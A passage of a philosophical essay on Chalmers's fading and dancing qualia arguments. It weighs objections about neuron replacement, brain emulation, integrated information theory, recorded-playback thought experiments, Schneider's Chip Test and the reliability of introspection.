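The speed of the field is a weak reason for thinking this. Light crosses 15 centimeters in half a nanosecond, whereas a neuron's spike lasts about a millisecond, two million times as long. A delay of a few nanoseconds would matter only if something in the neuron responded that quickly. An artificial part inside the brain would only have to respond to the field at its own location and add the right currents to it. It would not have to simulate the whole field, because the field would already be there.

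The radical claim is that the fundamental fields of physics are fields of qualia. This is compatible with an artificial part doing everything a neuron does. It implies only that such a part might not preserve the person's experience, and anyone who says that has to explain what happens to Joe at the basketball game.

Replies to the essay challenged both claims. Mitchell Porter, who once worked for Hameroff and shares some of Parra's sympathies, answered that the extra processes in a neuron mean only that a simulation must be somewhat more detailed. Parra replied that if consciousness is a substance, any emulation that leaves out the finer levels leaves out consciousness. This reply relies on the claim about physics and gives no further reason to think that an artificial part could not do a neuron's job.

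Derek Shiller asked how quantum-level facts about consciousness could influence what people believe about consciousness. If those facts had no influence, people's beliefs about their own experience would not depend on the truth. Parra expected the mechanism to be hard to find and suggested quantum entanglement as a candidate. Another commenter, VictorW, thought the amount of silicon required was a minor issue compared with whether silicon could support consciousness at all.

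### Adding inputs and outputs

Defenders of the thought experiment can answer most of these objections by improving the part. They can add a gas sensor if neurons respond to a gas, or electrodes if neurons affect one another through electric fields. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) argues more generally that anyone who thinks consciousness depends on a particular material has to identify what the material does, and that if another material can do the same thing, the difference between them is not decisive. In a discussion of *No software/hardware separation in the brain*, a commenter argued similarly that a model could include spikes in dendrites by adding a few layers of simple neurons, without any molecular detail.

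Most parts would not need all this equipment for long, because in Chalmers's series only the chips near the border with living tissue have to handle real chemicals. If the chips formed a cube replacing half the brain's hundred billion neurons, each side would be about 3,700 cells long, and about 80 million cells, or one in 600, would lie on the surface. More chips than that would need the equipment, because long fibers cross the border and hormones travel everywhere in the blood. All the chips would still have to calculate the effects of the missing chemistry in time.

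Some connections are harder to imitate. Block, whom Godfrey-Smith quotes, mentions gap junctions, which are direct openings between neighboring neurons that many kinds of molecule can pass through. A chip joined to a neuron by a gap junction would have to supply the right molecules and deal with those it received. As engineers add more chemistry, the part may become something close to an artificial cell. The fading qualia argument would still apply to such a part, but would show only that experience can survive when neurons are replaced with things very much like them.

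The dancing qualia argument requires less of an artificial part. Its backup circuit replaces one region, perhaps only a small area of the visual cortex, and has to work for only a few seconds. The only chemical signals it must physically reproduce are those that cross the region's border. As Seth says, the objections to gradual replacement also apply to dancing qualia, but they have less force there because growth factors and slow changes in the surrounding tissue hardly matter over a few seconds. Cao is agnostic, or even optimistic, about reproducing very specific capacities under restricted conditions.

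The replacement also doesn't have to be silicon. Johannes Brinz (2026), in *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, distinguishes a simulation, which shares only a mathematical structure with the brain, from a duplicate, which has the brain's relevant measurable properties and causal processes. Brinz suggests that analog chips with memristors (components whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through them) might duplicate neural computations. The replacement could also be a living neuron with some engineered proteins in place of its natural ones. *Diverse Intelligence*, a commentary on Seth, cites hybrids of evolved and engineered materials as one reason to doubt that anyone can set convincing limits on what could support consciousness.

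Some of these changes could very likely preserve a neuron's effects on the rest of the brain. For each one that does, Chalmers's arguments give a reason to think that it makes no difference to experience. But further changes might fail to preserve those effects well before we reached an ordinary computer chip.

### What the principle could still tell us about machines

Organizational invariance is a conditional claim, so it could be true even if no artificial part could do a neuron's job. The philosopher Bradford Saad makes this point against Seth in *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*. Seth treats the replacement argument as a defense of what he calls substrate flexibility, the idea that conscious states could occur in some materials other than carbon-based living tissue. Saad replies that Chalmers did not draw that conclusion, and that Cao's and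 Godfrey-Smith's objections count only against substrate flexibility.

The principle's real opponents think that a chip could do everything a neuron does and still make experience fade. Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, says that the burden of proof is on them. He thinks that if two systems learn, talk, cooperate and plan in equally sophisticated ways, it is possible that only one of them is conscious, but anyone who claims this needs to argue for it.

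Many supporters of biological views may not want to make that claim. In a report for the research organization Rethink Priorities, Christian de Weerd argues that most biological views can count as fine-grained versions of functionalism. Their supporters can agree that experience depends on what the brain's parts do, and add that very few materials can do the same things.

Seth objects that little follows about the actual world from imagining something that the laws of nature forbid. The objection is reasonable if the laws do forbid artificial neurons. A world in which silicon could do what a neuron's chemistry does might also have different laws linking matter to experience, and Chalmers's principle concerns the laws of this world. The objection is much weaker if artificial neurons are merely too large or too expensive to build. Nobody has wired a hundred billion miniature chips into a brain,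 but that gives no reason to think that experience would follow different laws if someone did.

The conditional reply therefore protects the principle but makes it much less useful for arguing that computers could be conscious, because anyone making that argument must also show that a computer could have the same functional organization as a conscious being. Experts often use the replacement scenario to argue for the possibility of conscious computers. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, lists gradual replacement among the reasons participants gave for thinking that digital minds are possible, but the scenario supports that conclusion only if one also accepts the duplicate premise.

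Denying the premise does not show that computers cannot be conscious, either. If Cao's argument succeeds, computers cannot have a human brain's organization, but an octopus also lacks that organization and may still feel pain. To rule out conscious computers, a critic needs what Saad (2024), in *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*, calls the biological requirement. This is the claim that, under the actual laws of nature, only something with biological states can have experiences. The difficulty of copying a neuron does not establish this claim.

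The principle would also remain useful for comparing one machine with another. Engineers routinely replace a component with one of a different design that does the same job, and Cao's argument gives no reason to think they couldn't do this in a conscious machine. If such a machine ever existed, Chalmers's arguments would be a reason to expect its experience to survive the replacement.

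## From a brain of chips to a brain run as software

The last system in Chalmers's replacement series has a separate chip for every neuron. All hundred billion chips work at once, and each signals to its neighbors over its own connections. A brain emulation on an ordinary computer instead stores a record of each neuron's state in memory, and a processor goes through the records one after another, computing what each neuron does next and updating its record. Someone could accept that the brain of chips is conscious and still deny that the computer is. Applying the fading qualia argument to emulations therefore requires further steps.

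### Merging the chips

The chips exchange digital signals, so an engineer can replace two neighboring chips with one that does both jobs and keeps a separate record for each neuron. The engineer can then merge that chip with another, and so on, until one processor updates every neuron in turn.

The processor must not overwrite its records too early. Suppose that, in the three-part device with a button and a bell, A, B and C are all on while someone holds the button down. The rules turn B off because C is on, and keep C on because B was on. A processor that overwrote each state as it went would switch B off, read B's new state, and switch C off as well. The bell would then ring on every other tick, instead of ringing for two ticks and staying silent for two. The processor needs one list for the present tick and another for the next, and it can change lists only after it has updated every part.

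Chalmers describes a parallel series in which tiny homunculi replace the neurons one by one. People of normal size could do the same job from outside the skull, using radios. The homunculi then "double up" on their tasks and leave written records of each component's state, until a single worker does everything. The result resembles Searle's Chinese room. Chalmers holds that if the causal organization survives, "even if it is only among a system of marks on paper", the same arguments suggest that the system has experiences. He doesn't expect the worker to have those experiences, because the worker is only "a sort of causal facilitator".

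This worker would be too slow to interact with living neurons. At one second per neuron, simulating a single millisecond would take more than 3,000 years. A processor taking a nanosecond per neuron would still need 100 seconds. To keep up with a living brain, it would have to update each neuron in a hundred-trillionth of a second. Light travels only about 3 micrometers in that time, so a processor that fetched, updated and stored one record before starting the next could not work that fast with a memory of any useful size.

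Changing the order of the steps avoids the problem. The surgeon first replaces every neuron with a chip, at normal speed. Engineers then give the chip brain simulated surroundings, slow both down together, and only then start merging chips. This order adds the assumption that slowing a brain down does not remove its experience. The fading qualia argument supports that assumption too, since the slowed brain makes the same judgments in the same order. If its experience had faded, it would be as badly mistaken about that experience as Joe is about his.

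### Whether the marks still affect one another

In the brain of chips, one chip acts on the next through a wire. Marks on paper do nothing by themselves, so to simulate neuron 5 making neuron 9 fire, the worker reads one mark, follows a rule and changes another. A critic can object that the worker, or the central program in a computer, now does all the causing, since the simulation stops if the worker stops.

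The marks still qualify under Chalmers's definition of functional organization, because it doesn't specify how one component must affect another. If someone secretly changed mark 5, the worker would write something different for neuron 9, and the difference would spread just as it would if neuron 5 had misfired. Needing outside help doesn't disqualify the marks either, because neurons stop without oxygen and chips stop without power.

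Unlike oxygen, though, the worker carries messages from one neuron to another. The worker is more like the wires in the brain of chips, which also carry messages, and no one concludes that those wires do all the causing. The difference is that all the neurons take turns using the one worker, as if they shared a single wire. The disagreement is about whether this sharing matters to experience, and a definition of functional organization cannot settle that.

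*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* proposes a test for whether a machine has a given organization or an observer is only reading it in. Its example is a system with two on-off parts, *x* and *y*, and an on-off input. At each tick, *x* takes *y*'s old value, and *y* comes on if exactly one of *x* and the input was on. A machine that stores *x* and *y* in two memory cells passes if altering either cell changes what follows in the way the rules require. This seems to favor the worker's marks, but the paper leaves open whether an ordinary stored-program computer running a brain simulation would pass, since that depends on how its hardware and software are organized together.

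### Integrated information theory

The most developed argument that the sharing does matter comes from integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi devised. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, start from features of experience that they consider self-evident, such as its unity, and ask what a physical system must be like to have them. They conclude that the system's parts must affect one another in a way that makes the whole constrain its own past and future states more than the parts do separately.

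In integrated information theory, Φ (phi) measures how much more a system specifies about its own causes and effects as a whole than as separate parts. To calculate it, one finds the division of the system that makes the least difference and measures what is lost. The higher the Φ, the more consciousness there is. When candidate systems overlap, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious.

A network in which signals only flow forward has zero integrated information (Φ), because no part's output comes back to affect it. Yet a large enough network of this kind can approximate the outputs of a network with feedback, at least over a limited number of steps. Tononi and Koch conclude that a feed-forward copy of a person could behave just like the person and feel nothing. According to *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025), even two systems that go through the same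 changes of overall state can differ in integrated information.

To assess an emulation, one applies the theory to the computer's physical parts, not to what the program represents. Because each transistor interacts directly with only a few others, Tononi and Koch suspect that the computer would break up into many tiny systems, each with very low Φ, whatever software it ran. Koch and several colleagues later analyzed a small model computer that simulates a simple integrated system and found that the two have fundamentally different causal structures. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) likewise says that, on this theory, simulating feedback on a serial computer does not reproduce the original's cause-effect structure.

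The theory has no objection to silicon. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a defense of it, says that an artificial brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural one would be conscious in the same sense as a person. The theory therefore treats the stages of the journey very differently:

| Stage | How one neuron's replacement affects another's | Isomorph by Chalmers's definition? | Likely verdict of integrated information theory |
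|---|---|---|---|
| Separate chips | Through its own connections | Yes | Conscious, if the physical feedback is similar enough |
| Merged groups of chips | Partly through shared processors | Yes, if each neuron keeps its own record | Less conscious |
| One processor | Only through the processor | Yes, if records count as components | Next to no experience |

According to integrated information theory, if the engineers merged only the chips that replaced the visual cortex, the subject's visual experience could fade while she still judged that the uniforms were bright red. The theory therefore implies that qualia could fade, although this may begin only after the engineers have replaced the last neuron.

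### Cerullo's objection and Shanahan's twin

In *The Problem with Phi*, Michael Cerullo (2015) treats this as a reason to reject the theory. He imagines tiny robots that replace a person's neurons but leave the computing to a distant conventional computer, which runs a feed-forward program and communicates with them by radio. Cerullo says that this hybrid would have zero Φ, so the theory implies that the person's experience fades. If the robots can switch the neurons off and on again, it implies that experience dances.

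Two details weaken his version. First, he says the subject would be aware of the fading but unable to report it, like Searle's trapped patient, so Chalmers's reply to Searle could be made here too. Second, a half-replaced brain would not have zero Φ, because its remaining neurons still affect one another. The feed-forward program also uses different parts for different moments, so it may not preserve the original organization. An emulation with one lasting record per neuron would be a clearer test, and the theory still implies that it would have almost no experience.

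Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the steps more carefully. His robots also relay signals to an outside computer, but once two connected neurons have both moved there, the connection between them moves too. The physical feedback that the theory requires therefore disappears gradually, and eventually the robots have nothing left to do.

Shanahan makes Tononi the patient without telling him. The new Twin Tononi keeps defending integrated information theory and insisting that he is conscious. Then someone shows him a scan of his inactive neurons. He can doubt the scan, give up his claim to be conscious, or give up the view that a simulated brain feels nothing. Shanahan thinks he would give up that view, since Tononi and Koch hold that one's own consciousness is the one fact beyond doubt.

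This is weak evidence, because the emulation guarantees that the twin says whatever Tononi would say in his place, whether or not the twin feels anything.

Shanahan then supposes that the procedure is reversible. Someone turns Tononi into his twin, tortures the twin, and turns him back. The restored Tononi remembers agony, although his theory implies that there was none. Shanahan asks whether Tononi would do it again for $10,000 if someone wiped the memory before restoring his neurons, and predicts that not even the most dedicated and impoverished believer would agree. He is probably right, but a believer can have a good reason to refuse, because someone who is 95 percent sure of the theory would be accepting a 1 in 20 chance of real torture.

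Shanahan's most serious objection is that a legitimate claim to know that one is conscious should be partly caused by one's being conscious. People don't work out their Φ before saying that they are conscious, and the twin says the same thing with hardly any Φ. Shanahan does imagine an exception, a system that, unlike a human brain, measures its own Φ by examining its hardware. If engineers moved this system onto low-Φ hardware, it would correctly report that it was no longer conscious.

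A defender could answer that the feedback connections that give Tononi's brain its high Φ also help to produce his speech. His experience would then help cause his claim, even though software could cause the same claim in another way. That makes his claim better grounded than his twin's, but it doesn't explain how he could tell which of the two he is.

### What defenders of the theory answer

Defenders accept that two systems can behave alike but differ in experience. *What we are is more than what we do* distinguishes "being" from "doing" and argues that consciousness is a matter of what a system is, so a computer might do everything a person does without being conscious. Tononi and Koch compare consciousness with mass. A computer that simulates a giant star does not bend the space around itself, and in their view a computer that simulates a brain does not produce experience.

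The comparison is weaker when the simulation replaces the original. If someone swapped the Sun for a computer simulating it, the Earth would leave its orbit, but when the surgeon swaps a visual cortex for an emulation with suitable connections, the rest of the brain carries on as before. Defenders of the theory can still say that something has gone, but no other part of the brain detects the loss.

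Moon and Pae (2018), in *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information*, argue that defenders of the theory cannot just accept this result as strange but true. The theory also implies that a large enough grid of simple logic gates would be more conscious than a person, and Tononi has defended such odd consequences by saying that science overrides common sense. Moon and Pae reply that the theory is too untested to override common sense, and that its axioms are themselves intuitions. They add that if a rational person can be wrong about whether experience is present, nobody can be certain of being conscious, yet the theory starts from that certainty.

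The charge about certainty is overstated. A conscious person's claim to be conscious need not be doubtful just because a zombie would make the same claim falsely, and Chalmers says much the same when he explains how he knows that he is not Joe. The complaint about authority is harder to answer, because the case against emulations depends on trusting the theory's axioms more than the principle that rational people can tell roughly what they are feeling.

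Functionalists can also dispute the calculation. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* objects that treating transistors as the units is a choice made by an outside observer, and that some combination of hardware variables might capture the machine's own organization better. It also questions the rule that only the level with the highest Φ is conscious. Without that rule, a simulation might have experience at the level of its simulated neurons, whatever the transistors were doing. The paper does not show that the rule is false, but the verdict on emulations depends heavily on the rule.

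### Playing a brain back to itself

Gradual replacement changes the brain's material but keeps its causal pattern. In *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022) propose doing the reverse, keeping the material and its activity but removing the causal pattern.

In their thought experiment, a participant sees a green light and presses a button to report it, while equipment records every spike in every neuron of her brain. The experimenters then play the recording back. An electrode in each neuron forces it to repeat its recorded voltage and overrides all other influences. Her neurons fire exactly as before and her finger presses the button, but no neuron causes another to fire. Next, the experimenters use light to block all the synapses, which doesn't change the firing. Finally, they cut out the visual cortex and move it away while still playing the recording to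 every cell. Repeatedly cutting the brain and moving the pieces apart would leave single neurons scattered across the world, all still firing as recorded.

Anyone who thinks that firing alone causes experience seems committed to saying that the scattered neurons see green. Gidon and colleagues ask readers who reject this at which step the experience disappears. Integrated information theory implies that it disappears at the first playback, because the electrodes already prevent the neurons from influencing one another. If experience does require that influence, a visual implant that controlled too many neurons at once might reduce what a blind patient sees.

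Gidon and colleagues think that several functionalist theories could allow the participant to stay conscious during playback. Chalmers's principle does not imply that she would, because playback destroys the functional organization. During the recording, neuron *b* fired because neuron *a* did, and would not have fired otherwise. During playback, *b* fires regardless of what *a* does. If the light turned red, the participant would still press the button for green, just as the tape of the bell goes on ringing after someone releases the button. Her experience could therefore disappear without contradicting the principle.

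Playing back a recording also differs from running an emulation because the recorded states do not affect one another. If the worker with the paper records stopped following the rules and copied out yesterday's pages instead, every mark would be the same as yesterday, but changing one would no longer affect the rest. The fading qualia argument does not apply to this copying, though it may apply to the worker who follows the rules.

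The follow-up, *Does neural computation feel like something?* (2025), simulates a small version of the experiment and makes the case harder. Its artificial subject has five cortical neurons in a ring, each receiving signals from the three before it. Green light switches on two input nodes and makes all five neurons fire, while red or blue light switches on only one node and makes one neuron fire. The researchers recorded the voltages of all five neurons under green light and played them back in two ways.

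One method overwrites each neuron's voltage. The other compares the voltage with the recording at every moment and injects current only to correct a difference. Under red light, the correcting device supplied the missing input, and all five neurons fired as if the light were green. Under green light, the voltages already matched the recording, so the device injected no current and the neurons drove one another just as they would have with it switched off.

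The device still prevents the network from doing anything else, so if the light had been red, the neurons would have fired as they do for green. The paper calls the device a "counterfactual eraser" because it removes only what would have happened in other circumstances. If experience consists in computation, and computation includes those other possibilities, then switching on a device that doesn't alter the brain's activity can change or even end an experience. The paper takes this to challenge the idea that consciousness arises from computation. It suggests that consciousness may depend on the possibilities built into living tissue, which nobody can erase without changing the tissue or its dynamics.

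Integrated information theory has the same strange consequence, as the paper acknowledges. According to the theory, a brain can have high Φ while every neuron is silent, as long as the neurons could still affect one another, and the idle device would greatly reduce Φ. The paper may be right that this is not a formal problem for the theory, which is about what a system is rather than what it does, but the result is just as odd.

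Organizational invariance avoids the paradox because it allows systems with different organizations to have the same experience. If the idle device changes the network's organization, the principle implies nothing about what the subject feels. The paradox is a problem for the stronger view that experience *is* computation, but Chalmers's arguments do not depend on that view.

It is also debatable whether the idle device changes the organization that matters. The paper says that it does, because the network can no longer reach some of its states. It contrasts the device with a pair of green glasses, which would also keep the subject from ever seeing red but would leave the cortex's own computation unchanged. One could reply that the device is more like the glasses than it seems, because the connections between the neurons are intact and work as usual. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism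 and Simulated Consciousness* offers a rule that supports this reply. Under that rule, machinery counts toward a system's organization only if it helps to produce what the system is actually doing, and an idle device does not.

The reasoning about Joe supports this reply. Suppose a scientist fits idle devices to a real person's neurons one at a time, while the person looks at a green light and thinks about how vivid it is. Her neurons go on producing those thoughts in the normal way. If her experience faded as devices were added, she would be wrong about it even though the devices had not yet changed anything that happens in her brain. Most people would find it easier to believe that she still sees green. This reasoning does not carry over to the overwriting kind of playback, because her neurons would no longer be producing her thoughts, and she might not be thinking at all.

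## Whether the subject would notice, and the charge of begging the question

The reasoning about the idle devices, like every other argument that uses Joe, depends on the noticing premise, that a rational, attentive person cannot be wrong about nearly all of her experience. If such a person can be that wrong, Joe's condition would be an unfortunate result of surgery, but it would not be absurd.

### An observed regularity or a truth about experience

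Chalmers presents the premise as an observed fact, but everyone whose judgments have been observed had a living brain. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Three Epistemic Problems for Any Universal Theory of Consciousness*, describes the general problem this creates for theories of consciousness. If researchers find that a feature goes with consciousness in humans, they have found it only in beings that also have a metabolism, animal drives and an evolutionary history, so they cannot tell from that sample whether the feature would be enough for consciousness without the rest.

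The noticing premise has the same problem. The evidence fits the claim that rational, attentive beings are right about their experience, but it fits equally well the narrower claim that such beings are right if they have living brains. The broader claim is simpler, and scientists often extend simple regularities beyond their samples, but they have to be more careful when the new cases differ from the old ones in the respect under dispute.

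It is also hard to check people's judgments about their experience. To find out whether someone sees scarlet and crimson as different, a psychologist might ask her to sort cards of the two colors. Joe would sort them perfectly. Tests like this measure how a person functions, so they could not detect a change in experience that left functioning the same. People can also examine their own experience, but then they are using introspection to check introspection.

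The premise would be more secure if it followed from the nature of experience. Some philosophers hold that a subject who has an experience is always in a position to know about it, a feature that Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, calls luminosity. If all experience is luminous, Joe could not exist, because he has dim experiences and cannot find out that they are dim. Schwitzgebel argues that we cannot learn whether luminosity is essential to consciousness by introspecting or by analyzing the concept of consciousness. Chalmers mentions a similar idea, that qualia are by nature such that subjects can notice differences between them, but he calls it controversial and doesn't rely on it.

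### Schneider's Chip Test

The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed using introspection during replacement as an actual test for consciousness. Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, describe and criticize her Chip Test. Surgeons temporarily suppress activity in one small part of a volunteer's brain and have a chip take over its function while she introspects. If she reports that some of her experience is missing, the surgeons stop; otherwise, they move on to the next part. The chips pass completely if the surgeons replace the whole brain and she never notices a loss.

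Schneider wants a test because she doesn't trust what a person with an entirely silicon brain would say. The chemical differences between carbon and silicon matter to life, so she thinks they might matter to consciousness too. She adds that people do a lot of sophisticated processing unconsciously, as practiced drivers do, and chips might do all of theirs that way. But she would trust a volunteer who has had only one small part of her brain replaced by a chip. Each chip has to be smaller than any region that a theory of consciousness treats as crucial, so that experience would disappear a little at a time and the volunteer could still notice.

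Chalmers, by contrast, thinks a trial of his backup switch would be pointless, partly because he and Schneider have different chips in mind. His chips preserve functional organization by stipulation, so the subject must report no change. Schneider thinks silicon chips will never match neurons at the finest level of detail, though they might at a coarser one, so her volunteer might report that something is wrong. One such report would not show that silicon is unsuitable, since the engineers might have connected the chip badly, but a long series of failures might.

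It is harder to learn anything from a volunteer who reports that all is well. Suppose someone starts out 50 percent confident that a chip supports experience. Let *a* be the probability that the volunteer reports no change if the chip does support it, and *b* the probability that she reports no change if it does not. After a report of no change, the person's confidence should be

a / (a + b).

With *a* at 90 percent (all the figures are invented), the result depends on *b*:

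| Chance of a report of no change if experience is lost | Confidence afterward that the chip supports experience |
|---|---|
| 90 percent | 50 percent |
| 45 percent | 67 percent |
| 9 percent | 91 percent |

In the top row, we learn nothing from the test. It is informative only if losing experience makes a complaint more likely, and Udell and Schwitzgebel see no reason to expect that from a well-designed chip.

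They illustrate this with a toy model of introspection. Suppose the brain has an introspection module, which determines what a person is experiencing by querying other regions and reading their replies. One of these, region B, normally hosts the experience of thirst. Surgeons replace region B with a chip that responds to every signal as the neurons would have. When the module queries the chip about thirst, it gets the usual reply, and the volunteer sincerely concludes that she still feels thirsty, whether or not the chip supports any experience of thirst.

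Schneider allows that someone could deliberately build a "sham" chip to fool the test, but she thinks this would be difficult and is unlikely. The toy case doesn't require deception, however, because an honest engineer also tries to make the chip's outputs match those of the neurons. The better the match, the less we can learn from the volunteer's report about her experience.

### The audience problem

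Udell and Schwitzgebel conclude that the Chip Test has an audience problem. People who already trust a silicon brain's reports do not need the test, and those who distrust such reports have similar grounds for distrusting a volunteer whose brain is partly silicon. Schwitzgebel makes the same criticism of Chalmers in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*.

Chalmers wants to persuade a reader who is undecided about whether Robot is conscious, and who therefore doesn't take Robot's word that it sees vivid red. The system next to Robot in the replacement series has a single neuron among its chips and says the same thing, so it would be odd to trust it while distrusting Robot. Experience would probably have faded out well before only one neuron was left, so Schwitzgebel considers two systems nearer the middle. One has had enough neurons replaced that it must be unconscious if Robot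 is. The other is closer to Chalmers and might still have some faded experience. The reader has reason to distrust the first system, and the second differs from it only slightly. We could extend our trust in Chalmers down the series or our distrust of Robot up it, and Schwitzgebel sees nothing in the setup that favors one over the other.

He argues that the problem arises on any view of introspection. Many philosophers think that introspection gathers information about experience and can be mistaken. On this view, Robot might introspect and falsely conclude that it sees red. If a complete set of chips can produce that mistake, a brain that is half chips might produce it too.

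Other philosophers think that introspection cannot be wrong, because a genuine introspective judgment contains the experience it is about. When someone in pain thinks "I am feeling *this*," the pain itself is part of the thought. Udell and Schwitzgebel list Chalmers among the people who hold such a view. On this view, Robot does not introspect, because it has no experience for its judgment to contain. It only produces sentences that sound introspective. The infallibility of introspection therefore helps only if Joe is really introspecting when he praises the uniforms.

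Chalmers can reply that his argument does not treat anyone's reports as evidence of experience. The premise is about conscious beings, so it covers Joe but not an unconscious Robot, and a reader can consistently distrust Robot and accept the premise. But the reader still needs a reason to think the premise holds for Joe. If Robot feels nothing, its processing can produce the judgment "I see vivid red" without any experience. Joe's processing has the same organization, and whatever dim experience he has makes no difference to it, so it is hard to see what would keep his judgment accurate.

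Schwitzgebel compares Joe to someone looking at a tree. A person with good eyesight can usually tell at fifty feet that a tree is green. If we replace it with a red tree and put a device in between that turns the red light green, she will say the tree is green, and nobody would be surprised or think worse of her eyesight. He thinks we should likewise expect introspection to fail when a chip sends exactly the signals that would normally accompany an experience of red.

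The comparison is fair if introspection works like eyesight, by picking up signals from something separate. But many people think that a headache, unlike a tree's color, is not separate from how it seems to the person who has it. They will find it much harder to accept that a misleading signal could make someone completely wrong about a headache.

Schwitzgebel also considers a model in which what a person experiences depends on what the introspection module itself represents. To make qualia dance on this model, surgeons would have to give the module its own silicon backup. Both versions would represent the apple in functionally the same way, so the subject would have no concept or memory with which to detect the change. He thinks something similar happens to everyone on a small scale. A person sees one shade of maroon, blinks, and doesn't notice that the next shade is slightly different,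 because her concepts and memory for color are too imprecise. He admits that a switch between red and green is far larger. People easily tell red from green in ordinary life, so the maroon example makes the failure easier to understand but doesn't make it seem likely.

In his 2026 book manuscript, Schwitzgebel still rejects the argument. He says that gradual replacement may be exactly the kind of case where we should expect introspective reports to fail, since the processes behind them are guaranteed to produce the same reports whether or not consciousness remains. He also cites Rosa Cao's doubts that the replacement is possible at all. The argument he criticizes there is simpler than Chalmers's, because it assumes the patient is still conscious on the basis of unchanged behavior and reports. An answer to Chalmers also has to explain why we should accept that someone like Joe could exist.

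### Whether Joe's introspection is working properly

Chalmers says that Joe has "no functional pathology," meaning that nothing is wrong with how his mind works. Ned Block disputes this in his 2023 book *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking*. As Mogensen reports, Block thinks it would be natural to say that Joe does have a pathology, because his introspective processes are misfiring completely. Chalmers argues that Joe has no pathology because he is a functional isomorph of a healthy person. Block objects that Chalmers begs the question by assuming that functional organization determines whether a mind is healthy.

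A compass next to a magnet has a similar ambiguity. Its needle turns freely and responds to the magnetic field around it, but it no longer points north. We could say that the compass is working, because its mechanism is fine, or that it isn't, because it gives the wrong direction, and still agree about how the needle moves. Similarly, Chalmers and Block agree about every signal in Joe's brain. Whether Joe has a pathology depends on whether introspection has to be accurate to count as working.

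Chalmers could avoid the circularity by dropping the word "pathology" and saying that people who reason sensibly, pay attention and remember what happened a moment ago are generally right about their experience. Joe seems to fit this description, and Chalmers would not have to assume that organization determines experience. But he would then be extending an observed regularity to a kind of brain that nobody has observed, and Block can refuse to extend it. Schwitzgebel quotes with approval Block's remark that familiar cases "provide no precedent for such massive unreliability." Chalmers would agree and treat this as evidence that Joe is not possible. A critic can answer that the lack of a precedent is weak evidence, because no familiar case involves replacing half of someone's brain.

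Mogensen accepts that Chalmers needs to state his assumptions about introspection more clearly and support them better. He also thinks there is obviously something bizarre about Joe, and says he would not be surprised if someone found a way to repair the argument.

### People who deny that they are blind

Some people are badly wrong about their experience. People with Anton syndrome, for example, have gone blind through brain damage but insist that they can see. Chalmers replies that these patients are not fully rational. He says that someone whose belief-forming processes are damaged might believe anything, even that she is Napoleon or that the moon is pink. Joe, by contrast, is sensible in conversation, and his beliefs fit together as well as anyone's.

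Mogensen thinks Chalmers still has to explain why it would be much harder to accept that Joe could be blind without noticing than to accept that Anton syndrome exists. One relevant difference is that a patient with Anton syndrome claims to see but fails when tested. If a doctor holds up a pen and asks what it is, she has to guess or make something up, whereas Joe says "a pen" and could copy down what was written on it. Her false belief is therefore part of a wider breakdown that other people can observe. A critic can answer that she fails such tests only because the damage took away her visual abilities along with her experience. Joe's chips preserve those abilities, so we would not expect to see a breakdown even if his experience had gone.

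The syndrome shows that a conscious person can be wrong about whether she is having any visual experience. Chalmers therefore needs to restrict his argument to rational subjects, but the patients are not evidence that a rational subject could make the same mistake.

Hypnosis may be a better example. In a comment on Schwitzgebel's post, David Duffy suggests comparing Joe with people under hypnotic pain relief. Someone who puts a hand in ice water normally says it is painful. After hypnotic suggestion, one person might say it is painful but doesn't hurt, and another that it is not painful at all, although a racing heart could suggest otherwise. If the second person is in severe pain and sincerely denies it, a rational person can be badly wrong about a strong experience. But Duffy also mentions that the person may not be attending to the sensation, or that the brain may be blocking the signals,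 in which case the report could be true.

The premise faces a more general threat from theories that place experience in local sensory activity. According to the neuroscientist Victor Lamme, visual experience can arise from activity that loops within regions at the back of the brain, without involving the wider networks a person uses to think and report. Mogensen points out that such activity need not be available to introspection. If Lamme is right, healthy people may have visual experiences that they cannot report, and a mismatch between experience and judgment does not require brain damage. Block accepts a theory much like Lamme's and also thinks that experience requires a biological basis, so he has reasons independent of Joe's case for doubting the premise.

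Local theories suggest that people fail to report experiences they are having, but Joe's main mistake is the opposite: he reports vivid experiences he doesn't have. The unreported experiences also tend to be outside a person's attention, whereas Joe is looking at the uniforms and thinking about their colors. So Lamme's theory weakens the general idea that experience and judgment must match, but it does not predict that anyone makes Joe's mistake.

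Chalmers cannot dismiss such theories just by pointing out that people are unaware of unreported experiences. Schwitzgebel notes that anyone who relies on introspection to choose between theories of consciousness risks assuming from the start that all experience is open to introspection.

### Beliefs that change with the experience

An opponent might return to the idea that Joe's words refer to whatever color experience he is having, so his thought "the uniforms look like *this*" stays true as red fades to pink.

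Hawthorne's *Direct Reference and Dancing Qualia* describes a case that shows the limits of this defense. Fred and Twin Fred are physically identical. Someone tells each of them that, over the next five minutes, the color on the right side of his visual field will change several times without his noticing. This is a lie in the case of Fred, who sees uniform red throughout, but it is true of Twin Fred, for whom the right side switches between red and blue.

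At three points, each of them makes a judgment that he would express with the words "thus is thus," where each "thus" picks out a color experience he is attending to:

| Time | What they compare | Fred | Twin Fred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two minutes | The left side with itself | True, and trivially so | True, and trivially so |
| Three minutes | The left side with the right | True | True, because the right side happens to be red |
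| Four minutes | The left side with the right | True | False, because the right side is now blue |

Hawthorne argues that philosophers who believe Twin Fred is possible should not accept the theory that the content of such a thought is just the experiences it picks out. On that theory, Twin Fred's judgments at two and three minutes have the same content, since both are judgments that red is red. But he is right to hesitate over the later one, as the error at four minutes shows.

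The same example shows why Joe would still be mistaken even if his beliefs changed. Twin Fred can always think truly "the right side looks like *this*," whatever is there. But he goes wrong when he compares two experiences, as Joe does when he compares scarlet with crimson.

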